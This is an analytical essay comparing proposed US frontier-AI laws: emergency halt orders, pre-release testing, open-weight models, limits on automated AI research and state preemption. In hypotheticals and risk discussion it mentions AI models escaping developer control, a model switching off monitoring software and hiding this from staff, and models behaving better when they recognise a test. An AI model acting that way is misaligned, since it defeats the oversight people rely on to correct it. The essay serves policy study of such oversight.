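These provisions address the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. With no people involved, a company's models might improve faster than anyone could test them. Evaluators could end up applying a standard written for one model to a much more capable successor.

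Inputs such as chips, computing time or electricity are easier to limit because a regulator can count them before training starts. But a limit on computing does little about better training methods, which have already let Anthropic advance the frontier with models below the July bill's threshold. A strict limit would give companies even more reason to look for methods that need less computing.

A limit on the growth of capabilities deals with the real concern but is much harder to apply, because there is no agreed scale for measuring whether a model is, say, 20 percent more capable than the last one. A model might improve slowly at writing and very quickly at breaking into computers, so CAISI would need separate limits for the abilities it worried about most. A company also can't be sure how capable a model will be before training it. In practice, the limit would often govern what a company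 does with a model that turns out stronger than expected, for example by requiring the company to keep the model out of use until the evaluators catch up.

The word "specify" suggests that the company would propose its own numerical limits. If CAISI had to accept them, the company could set them so high that it would never reach them.

Hashim and colleagues conclude that the provision on human oversight would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development. That seems right, though CAISI could choose not to use this power. Even under such a ban, AI systems could propose experiments, write the code and run the tests, as long as people supervised them to the level CAISI specified.

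How much this would slow companies down would depend on that level. Having a researcher approve each major training run would take someone a few hours. Having people read every line of code an AI system writes would remove most of the speed that makes automation attractive. The word "meaningful" presumably rules out a manager who approves thousands of changes a day without reading them, but CAISI would have to decide how much attention is enough.

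The House bill that would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own would usefully complement the SAFE AI Act. Otherwise, CAISI would be setting limits on such research without knowing how much of it AI systems can do.

The biggest objection to these limits is that they would not bind developers in China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If American companies had to slow down by six months, they could lose most or all of that lead.

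Supporters can partly answer this by noting that CAISI could consider the lead when setting a limit, and that a limit on every American developer would reduce the pressure on each to hurry because the others might. That pressure makes caution harder, and no company can remove it alone. But a domestic limit would not address competition from abroad. Doing that would probably require an agreement with China.

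Some limit has support outside Congress. A poll for Transformer, the publication Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to make sure people "remain in control of the future", though a company can support that goal and still oppose a legal limit on its own growth.

### Eighteen months

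Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed the act in its first month, January 2027, most duties would not begin until July 2028. But the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

Eighteen months is a long delay given the estimate that Hedlin cites. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, anyone will be able to download a model with the hacking skills of today's best closed one well before the standards apply. The delay is also hard to reconcile with the urgency of Beyer's appeal in September.

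Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would have to hire evaluators, develop tests and write standards. If it rushed, the standards might be useless or a court might strike them down. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the first assessment by an IVO could have taken about two years to arrive, so 18 months isn't slow by comparison.

Most of the duties don't seem to need to wait for the slowest ones. To receive incident reports, the government needs a definition of an incident, a secure channel and a few people to read the reports. Companies can publish safety frameworks without any new science, and California already requires the largest developers to do so. Congress could start both within a few months and leave the binding standards for later. Early reports would also help CAISI decide which dangers to write standards for first.

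The emergency power fills only part of the gap. To use it well, the Secretary needs evidence that a model is dangerous, and the evaluators who would supply the best evidence might not be in place yet. Until they are, the Secretary would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary testing agreements, the companies' own auditors and whatever the companies chose to disclose.

### Would it end open-weight models?

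Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download and modify the model. Some need specialized hardware, while others are small enough to run on a personal device, as Hedlin explains. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies that have been downloaded.

Such a developer releases a model by publishing it, and could therefore object that the draft would require a government license to publish. It could also argue that no official would ever approve a frontier model that anyone could download and alter.

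Under the draft SAFE AI Act, a model would have to meet the standards, and the Secretary could block its release. This differs somewhat from licensing, the term Hashim and colleagues use for the approvals in Schiff's MONITOR Act, which they say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If officials did nothing, a developer whose model had passed its tests could still release it, whereas a developer waiting for a license could not. But developers would face a similar wait under the SAFE AI Act if there were too few evaluators to test models promptly.

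None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe bars developers from publishing model weights, but the standards could still be much harder for an open-weight model to meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off, and evaluators could reasonably give it credit for those protections. They would have to assume that someone will strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so they would need to test it without them. A model that would pass when run on the company's servers might therefore fail if its weights were published.

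So the charge is partly right for the most capable models but much weaker for small ones, which no sensible definition of a frontier model would include. Large open-weight models that trail the frontier by several months fall in between. A fixed computing threshold would eventually cover many of them, but one that rose with the best models might not.

Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. For example, in a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and, to keep a film off the screen, to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. The November announcement's promise of "due process" is a start, but the draft would need specific deadlines and a quick route to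 a judge to meet a similar standard.

A more practical objection is that if the act discouraged American developers from publishing weights, people who wanted an open-weight model would be more likely to choose a Chinese one that no US evaluator had tested. American evaluators can't work inside a Chinese company without China's consent. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable Chinese open-weight models, and argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or it will cede the global market for them to China.

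Supporters reply that only a check before release works for these models. The Secretary can order a company to shut down an online service, but no order can delete copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Exempting open-weight models would also let any company easily avoid the standards by publishing its weights.

This is a strong argument for testing open-weight models before release, though it doesn't show how strict the standard should be. CAISI could answer much of the objection by publishing a separate standard for these models that states which capabilities a model may have with its safeguards removed. Developers would then know before paying for training whether they were likely to be allowed to release the model.

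## Federal power to correct, block or halt a model

Both House plans would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from using or releasing a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would make this an emergency measure that the Secretary would have to justify. The SAFE AI Act also has an emergency power, but it would make passing the government's tests a routine step before release.

### What the White House does without a statute

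The government already reviews frontier models before release, by agreement with the companies. Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ Roll Call, described the reviews set up by President Trump's executive order as voluntary. In June the White House was still skeptical of "any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies", according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Six months later, its SI Force has taken what seems a much less voluntary approach, giving developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

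If Hashim and colleagues are right that this already amounts to licensing, companies are waiting for an approval that no statute requires. They have reasons to cooperate, since the government is a large customer and controls exports of the technology. The arrangement is quick and flexible, but a company that is told no informally has no order to appeal, and a later president could quickly end the arrangement.

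The July FRONTIER bill would restrict this informal power. An emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. The bill would therefore take some power from the White House and give Commerce more. An official could still try to avoid the clause by citing a different reason for the restriction, and a judge would have to decide whether to believe it.

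### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, like the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would let the government block dangerous models. The detailed rules are in the July bill, and Trahan could still change them in the full text of her revision.

The July bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can act without that official's agreement. An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. It can apply to any frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO.

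The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm has to reach roughly the June draft's threshold, 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of these ways:

- It gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
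- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be a year away, even though "imminent" suggests days. A Secretary who wanted to act early would rely on that reading, and a company would argue that it makes the word "imminent" meaningless. The sponsors should settle this in the new text, because it determines whether the power is for rare emergencies or for any model that is dangerous enough.

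An order comes in two stages. The first is a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination, before completing any technical assessment. The company normally gets notice first and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

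To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding, with facts and reasons, and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate". The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also rules on the company's challenge to it.

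The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then in the appeals court there. The district court must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. In practice, the judge asks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion, even if the judge would have decided differently.

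Companies have much less recourse under the bill at the provisional stage. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A Secretary who let a provisional order lapse after 45 days might never have to defend it in court. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long delay in the middle of a product launch.

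The Secretary can limit an order to certain users, purposes or safeguards, so a company might have to withdraw a model from the public while security researchers kept using it. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met.

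Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to issue any. An IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within days, while the Secretary has no deadline for responding. The required reports to Congress cover the orders issued and their outcomes, and don't have to mention referrals the Secretary turned down. Adding those referrals would be an easy improvement, because ignoring a warning is at least as worrying as overreacting to it.

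### Corrections short of a shutdown

Most safety failings are not emergencies. Suppose an evaluator finds that 400 employees can copy a model's weights when only 20 need to. The company should have to fix this, but nobody would shut down the model over it.

The July bill has no good tool for that case. An emergency order must describe any correction that would remove the danger, but the Secretary can issue such an order only if the risk is catastrophic and imminent. Otherwise, a company can respond to the evaluator's recommendations on time without fixing the failing. The bill also requires Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this requirement appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it probably refers to corrections by the IVO.

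A corrective order, in which Commerce tells a developer to fix a specific failing by a set date, would fill this gap. It would also make officials less tempted to misuse the emergency power, because they would no longer have to choose between overreacting and doing nothing. The wording of the revised FRONTIER Act should let Commerce issue a corrective order on less evidence than a shutdown requires, since the cost to the company is usually lower. It should also give the company a quick way to object, because some corrections, such as retraining a model, could cost more than taking it offline for a month.

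The SAFE AI Act could handle many such failings through its safety standards. If a standard limited access to the weights, for example, officials could enforce that limit without first arguing about whether disaster was near. But standards cover only failings that someone foresaw when writing them, while a corrective order can also deal with one that nobody expected.

### Blocked releases and emergency halts in the SAFE AI Act

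The December draft's test for blocking a release is whether the model seems unacceptably dangerous, which is a lower bar than an emergency. For example, a model that could help a criminal with a plan that takes several years might be unacceptable to release even if it poses no immediate danger.

The separate emergency power is closer to the one in the July bill. The November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office described it as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" is arguably stricter than the July bill's "present or impending", but "serious" could cover much less than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The announcement gave no standard of proof, time limit or route of appeal.

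| | FRONTIER Act emergency order (July bill) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | For a blocked release, unacceptable danger; for an emergency halt, serious and immediate danger |
| Standard of proof | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing | Not set in the November announcement |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Not set in the November announcement |
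| Appeal | Hearing in Commerce, then the federal courts in Washington | "Due process" promised in the November announcement |
| Start | On enactment | Emergency power almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |

The Administrative Procedure Act lets companies challenge the final decisions of most federal agencies in court. Unless the SAFE AI Act replaced those rules, a developer could sue over a blocked release and ask the judge to suspend the block during the case. The developer might get to court sooner than under the July bill, which doesn't allow court review during the provisional stage.

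A model can lose much of its commercial value in six months, so a block that lasts until the Secretary changes course could amount to a permanent ban. The July bill makes the government justify its order again every 90 days, and the SAFE AI Act should have a similar requirement. The Act could also give the company a right to a new test whenever it changes the model.

### A hypothetical: the model that can break into power companies

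Suppose a very large developer trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. In a sealed test environment, the model breaks into a copy of the control software used by several regional power companies, without human help. No employee has used it for ordinary work yet, but the company wants them to start because the model programs better than any it has built before.

The July bill leaves the first decision to the company, which must compare the result with the danger thresholds in its own safety framework and decide whether to use the model internally. It doesn't have to file an incident report, because nobody has stolen the weights or been hurt, and the model hasn't escaped or deceived anyone. The revised act's rule on near misses might not change this, because the test worked as intended and it's hard to say what harm was narrowly avoided.

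The government would therefore probably hear about the model from the company's IVO. The IVO would have access to the company's records and staff, but it would have to ask the right question at the right time. If the new capability invalidated the IVO's earlier finding that the company's precautions were acceptable, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report. If it judged the risk catastrophic and imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

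The company would then argue that a model in a sealed environment threatens nobody. The Secretary could reply that the company plans to connect the model to its own network next week, and that the model has just shown it is good at getting through networks. That seems enough to justify a provisional order. A sensible order would let testing continue in isolation and forbid any other use until the company improved its containment.

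If the company asked for a hearing on the tenth day, the Secretary would have until day 40 to decide. The provisional order would lapse on day 45, leaving five days to issue a final one. A final order issued just before day 45 would last until about day 135. The company could ask a judge to look at the evidence only after the Secretary issued the final order.

Once the SAFE AI Act's main provisions were in force, government evaluators inside the company would test the same model before any internal use, so they would see the break-in themselves. If the safety standards included a limit on hacking ability and the model exceeded it, the company would have to add safeguards and try again, even without proof that an attack was coming.

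If no standard covered the capability, the outcome would be less certain. The blocking power that Hashim and colleagues describe applies to release, and the company isn't releasing anything yet. The Secretary might have to use the emergency power, and would then face the same argument about the sealed environment.

During the first 18 months, with no standards and perhaps no evaluators in place, the company could find the capability in its own test, keep the result to itself and start using the model. The Secretary might never learn of a reason to halt it. The July bill's arrangements wouldn't be much better in that period, since its IVOs might not have reported yet either.

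Both plans would need a simple extra rule requiring a developer to tell Commerce promptly when a test shows that a model could cause a catastrophe, even if nothing has gone wrong. An email would be enough. Without this rule, the emergency powers depend on someone outside the company discovering the danger.

### A judge's order or a license

In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's proposal would require a judge's order to stop a model, whereas Schiff's MONITOR Act would require permission to release one.

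Anthropic had been circulating its draft bill among lawmakers when Politico obtained a copy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same numerical thresholds as in the July bill. The draft covers fewer dangers than the July bill. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so a model that helped someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon would not clearly qualify.

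The main difference is who decides. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

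Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model alone, which is a serious flaw but easy to fix. Hashim thinks the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

Anthropic's draft is also slower because its evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, while the July bill starts the 72 hours when the IVO decides that the risk exists. Under the draft, an evaluator who found something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it.

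The case for involving a judge is reasonable. Hashim attributes the draft to a company that wanted to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That motive may be self-interested, but the fear has some basis, and other developers have reason to share it. Under the July bill, a hostile Secretary could shut down a company's best model for 45 days, judge the company's objection in-house and let the order lapse before any court could look at the evidence.

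Congress could instead let an order take effect immediately, then give the company a hearing before an independent judge within a week or two. This would protect the public during the dispute and protect the company from a long shutdown based on weak evidence. Letting the judge appoint a technical expert would also help, because a judge reviewing the order "without deference" must interpret the test results afresh and may never have tested a model.

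Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It promised to change the language on state laws. Hashim reported that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, suggested future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints.

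Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3, would bar the release of an advanced model until the government approved it. Under Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, a model could be released unless the government intervened. The SAFE AI Act is in between, since it would require tests but not a license.

Schiff had been moving in this direction for months. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for the law to require them everywhere. A license requirement has a practical advantage over an emergency order because it gives the company a strong incentive to hand over its evidence quickly. It also solves the problem of a Secretary who ignores a warning, because a model stays unreleased if the Secretary ignores the application.

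The disadvantage is that officials can stop a model just by being slow. They would not need a finding or evidence, and the company would struggle to appeal because there would be no decision to challenge. A deadline for each application would help, but Congress would then have to choose what happens when officials miss it. If the model is approved automatically, an overloaded office could let a dangerous model through.

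A license for release also wouldn't resolve the problem in the power-company hypothetical, where the danger begins when the company's own staff start using the model. The SAFE AI Act's test before internal use addresses that danger better than a license would, and the July bill's power over internal use offers at least some protection.

### Can the government test well enough?

All these powers depend on being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If nobody can do that reliably, a licensing office will either hold up harmless models or approve dangerous ones, and a Secretary with emergency powers won't know when to use them.

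In the hypothetical, the test shows only that the model can break into a copy of some control software. To issue an order under the July bill, the Secretary must also conclude that this ability creates a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar disaster. That depends on whether the real power companies have fixed the flaw, who could get access to the model, and how quickly engineers could restore power. AI evaluators may know little about these things, so Commerce would need help from people who run power grids.

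Hacking is one of the easier dangers to test, because testers can see whether the model broke into the target system. Testing whether a model would evade its developer's control is much harder, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. The Secretary could therefore have good evidence for an emergency order about cyberattacks but very little for one about loss of control, even though both are grounds for such an order.

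CAISI has a useful but modest record. In 2024 it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and got past the safeguards in most of their attempts. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and found the DeepSeek models less capable and much easier to hijack. These tests show that CAISI's staff can compare models and break safeguards, but the staff didn't have to convince a hearing officer that a catastrophe was imminent or defend their methods against a company's lawyers.

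CAISI's $15 million appropriation has to cover computing as well as salaries, and a thorough hacking test can involve thousands of long attempts by an expensive model. The June draft's $100 million a year was more realistic for an office whose findings might lead to the shutdown of a product worth billions.

CAISI's legal position is also unsettled. DLA Piper noted that the June draft borrowed text from an older bipartisan bill under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director. Later that month, a text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have allowed the Secretary to study whether CAISI should become a separate agency within Commerce and what further authority it should have. Congress will have to answer these questions before it gives CAISI the job of deciding which models are safe.

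Another weakness of the July bill is that it lets the Secretary stop a model but gives Commerce no right to test it. Officials can demand an extra assessment by an IVO, but only of a very large developer. For a smaller one, the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, published documents and whatever the company volunteered. Before a final order, staff must apply any methods the Secretary has published for judging these risks. That's good practice, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish such methods, so a Secretary could avoid this requirement by publishing none.

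Of these plans, the MONITOR Act depends most on good tests, because officials must reach a decision on every advanced model. The SAFE AI Act depends on them nearly as much, and the government would have to do the testing itself. An emergency power depends on them less, because it would still be useful if officials could recognize only the most obvious dangers, such as a model that has already broken out of a test environment and attacked another company.

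That is a good reason to start the emergency power immediately, as both House plans would, and to delay the broader powers until CAISI can support them. But Congress shouldn't delay CAISI's funding. If it provides the money only when the SAFE AI Act's main duties begin, the government will have the power to block a release before it has the staff to evaluate it.

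## State laws: a federal minimum or a single national rule

Both November plans would let states keep or pass stronger rules than the federal ones. For Trahan, this reverses the bill she introduced four months earlier. The two House groups now agree on the subject that caused the most anger in June, but they disagree with the earlier bills and with the White House, which wants a single national rule.

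The two proposals may still differ over weaker state rules. A federal minimum can displace state rules that require less, or it can leave them in force. The choice matters even though a company that meets the stricter rule has usually met the weaker one too. California's law, for example, has companies send incident reports to a California agency. If a faster federal deadline displaced California's slower one, the state could lose its right to get the report.

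Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promised in November that states could adopt "stronger protections" and didn't mention weaker ones. If a federal law left the question open, the courts would apply their usual test, under which federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A later state deadline creates neither problem, so weaker state rules would probably survive unless Congress wrote a clause to remove them.

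### From a freeze to a floor

The June draft had the broadest preemption clause of the series. Its Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Roll Call reported that the bar would have lasted three years and that states could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

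Where development ends is unclear. A rule on how a company tests a model before release is surely about development, but a rule on reporting an accident six months after release may not be. DLA Piper thought the language could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override them. DLA Piper's reading fits the words better, at least for safety frameworks and testing. Companies and states could have spent much of the three years in court over whether the draft also preempted state rules on incident reports.

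In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that its "sweeping preemption" made it "net-negative as written".

The July bill was narrower. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' purchases and use of AI. According to the office's official summary, the clause was aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

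The July clause was harsher than the June one in that it had no expiry date, so states would have had to wait for Congress to repeal it.

The word "new" in the clause more likely means "additional to the federal duties" than "passed after this act". The second reading would save California's law, which is already in force, but the clause stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the official summary names California's law as a target. If "new" does mean "additional to the federal duties", a state could copy those duties word for word and enforce them itself, which the sponsors may not have intended.

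The clause also did not clearly block the harshest kind of state law, a ban on releasing models with certain abilities, because such a ban would not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer would argue that the bill's exceptions imply that these bans are blocked, since the exceptions protect state rules on AI users only where those rules put no duties on developers. That argument might succeed, but it is strange for a clause that clearly overrides a state reporting deadline to leave it uncertain whether a state can ban a release.

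A more serious problem is that the federal duty to report incidents would not cover models below the bill's computing threshold, while the ban on state reporting rules applied to incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. If an efficient model below the threshold escaped its developer's control, federal law would not require a report, and states could not require one either. California's law uses the same computing threshold, so little protection would be lost at first, but California could never lower its threshold.

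The timing was also careless. Commerce would have had 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports, but the preemption clause would have taken effect immediately. For up to six months, California could not have required reports, and Commerce might not have been ready to receive them. Incidents could have gone unreported, except for emergencies that had to be reported to law enforcement.

Trahan's federal minimum would fix most of these problems because state laws that go further would remain in force. It would not fix the computing threshold, but states could cover models that the federal law misses.

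### What the three states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

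New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California, New York doesn't require an outside audit.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits begin in 2028.

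These laws have a lot in common, and federal drafters borrowed from them. IAPP's *A view from DC* found the June draft "remarkably similar to all three state frameworks" in scope, and said it would turn the states' approach into national law. The July bill's definition of a deceptive model also follows California's closely.

But small differences in wording can matter more than the deadlines. California counts stolen model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The July bill dropped that condition, so a theft of weights that hurt nobody would require a federal report but not a Californian one.

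### One incident under a freeze, a ceiling and a floor

Suppose a large developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, that one of its frontier models has switched off some monitoring software during ordinary coding work and hidden this from staff. Assume the episode is serious enough to qualify as a critical safety incident under every law involved.

With only state law in force, the company has to report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9, and to California by March 21. The audit that Illinois requires that year lets an outsider review how the company handled the matter.

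The June draft, as DLA Piper reads it, would put all three state duties on hold. The company would have 15 days to file a federal report, so the government closest to getting an answer by Thursday would instead wait until March 21. That would give the company 12 extra days, even though the law was meant to strengthen oversight. Illinois would be better off, because the June draft called for an independent check twice a year.

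The July bill would require one report, to Commerce, by Thursday morning. State attorneys general could opt in to receive it. A yearly federal compliance audit would replace the Illinois one, and if the company was in the top tier, an IVO would also assess it. For this company and this incident, the public would lose very little under the ceiling. It would lose more if New York later decided that three days was too long and wanted reports within one, because the ceiling would prevent that change.

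If federal law set a minimum that included a 72-hour reporting rule, the company would report to both Commerce and New York by Thursday. California's later deadline and the Illinois audit would probably still apply.

| State duty | June freeze (on DLA Piper's reading) | July ceiling | November floor, with a 72-hour federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: report within 15 days | Suspended for three years; federal deadline is also 15 days | Displaced; federal deadline is 72 hours | Probably stands, unless the final text displaces weaker rules |
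| New York: report within 72 hours | Suspended for three years; federal deadline is 15 days | Displaced by an equal federal deadline | Should stand, though it is equal rather than stronger |
| Illinois: yearly audit from 2028 | Suspended for three years; federal check twice a year | Displaced; yearly federal audit, plus an IVO for the largest developers | Stands where it requires more than the federal audit |

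If the final text of either plan protects only "stronger" state laws, a company could argue that an equal deadline, such as New York's, gets no protection. Protecting state laws that are "at least as strong" would avoid that argument.

### The case for one national rule

When Obernolte and Trahan released the June draft, they wrote in an op-ed quoted by DLA Piper that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." A company trains a model in one state and sells it in all of them. If the model helps someone release a pathogen in Ohio, the developer's proper filings in California don't help the victims. People in states with no frontier law deserve the same protection as Californians, and only Congress can provide it.

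The legislature of one large state can also end up setting policy for the whole country. A developer can't easily build one model for New York and another for Texas, so it will usually build to the strictest state's rules and sell the result everywhere. Texans may like a policy written in New York, but they didn't elect the legislators who wrote it and can't vote them out.

The states also lack the federal government's classified information about weapons and its intelligence on foreign hackers. Few states could hire even a dozen people able to test frontier models, and if several tried, they would compete for the same experts.

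Having to follow several sets of rules could do harm in an emergency. In the first three days after a model escapes, a company's best engineers should be finding and containing it. Each additional report takes some of their time, and differences between legal definitions take up more of the lawyers' time. Each report also puts details of an ongoing security failure on another government's computers, where a hacker could steal them.

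Peters, a Democrat, also preferred uniform rules to a patchwork of fifty state laws, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026). The case for uniformity isn't only an argument for less regulation, since someone who wants strict rules can reasonably want them to be the same nationwide.

Preemption also gives Congress something to offer companies, which have more reason to support a federal bill that replaces several sets of state rules with one than a bill that adds federal duties to state ones. According to Stan, the September Senate draft offered this trade by pairing new federal powers with an override of state AI laws. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding the states will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of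 the federal government involved. If a federal minimum can't pass but a good single national rule can, people in the 47 states without a frontier law would be better off with the national rule.

### The December 2025 order

President Trump has pushed for a single national rule without waiting for Congress. Jung recounts that in November 2025 he said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of a patchwork of 50 state regimes. A month later he signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence."

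The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and put some of those states' federal broadband money at risk. An earlier draft had named SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act among the laws it objected to, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

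An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The draft listed its likely arguments: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The first argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though most pork sold in California comes from other states. The Court refused to strike down a law merely because it affects how businesses operate elsewhere. The second argument is weak against frontier laws because there are hardly any federal regulations on the subject.

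A federal floor would make the task force's job harder still. The Constitution lets Congress approve state laws that might otherwise interfere too much with interstate commerce, if it does so clearly. If either House plan became law with a clear enough clause protecting state frontier laws, SB 53 would gain a defense it doesn't have today. The floor would then help defend state laws as well as leave them in place, which gives the White House a good reason to oppose it.

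The White House has changed its position on federal rules more than its position on state rules. IAPP pointed out that less than three months before the June draft, the administration's policy framework had opposed new federal rulemaking machinery for AI. The administration was not really asking for a national standard then, because it wanted neither federal nor state rules. Its argument for a single standard is more credible now that it reviews models before release and tells companies to hire auditors, but the standard it offers is still mostly voluntary.

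### The case for leaving the states alone

The best argument for state authority is that states acted first. California had a frontier law in force before either House group had published any text, and Congress still hasn't passed one. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) described state lawmakers as "on edge" about the June draft because Washington had tried to preempt state AI laws before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. That moratorium offered almost nothing in return, so the vote is weaker evidence about a bill that combines preemption with real federal duties. But the earlier attempt explains why the states don't trust the offer.

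Federal law is also slow to change. The June draft's 15-day deadline would have matched the oldest state law but not New York's improvement on it. The July bill caught up, but its drafters had a newer state law to compare it with. A permanent ceiling on state laws would have denied later drafters that comparison. Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits will produce evidence that Congress could use about whether yearly audits find anything.

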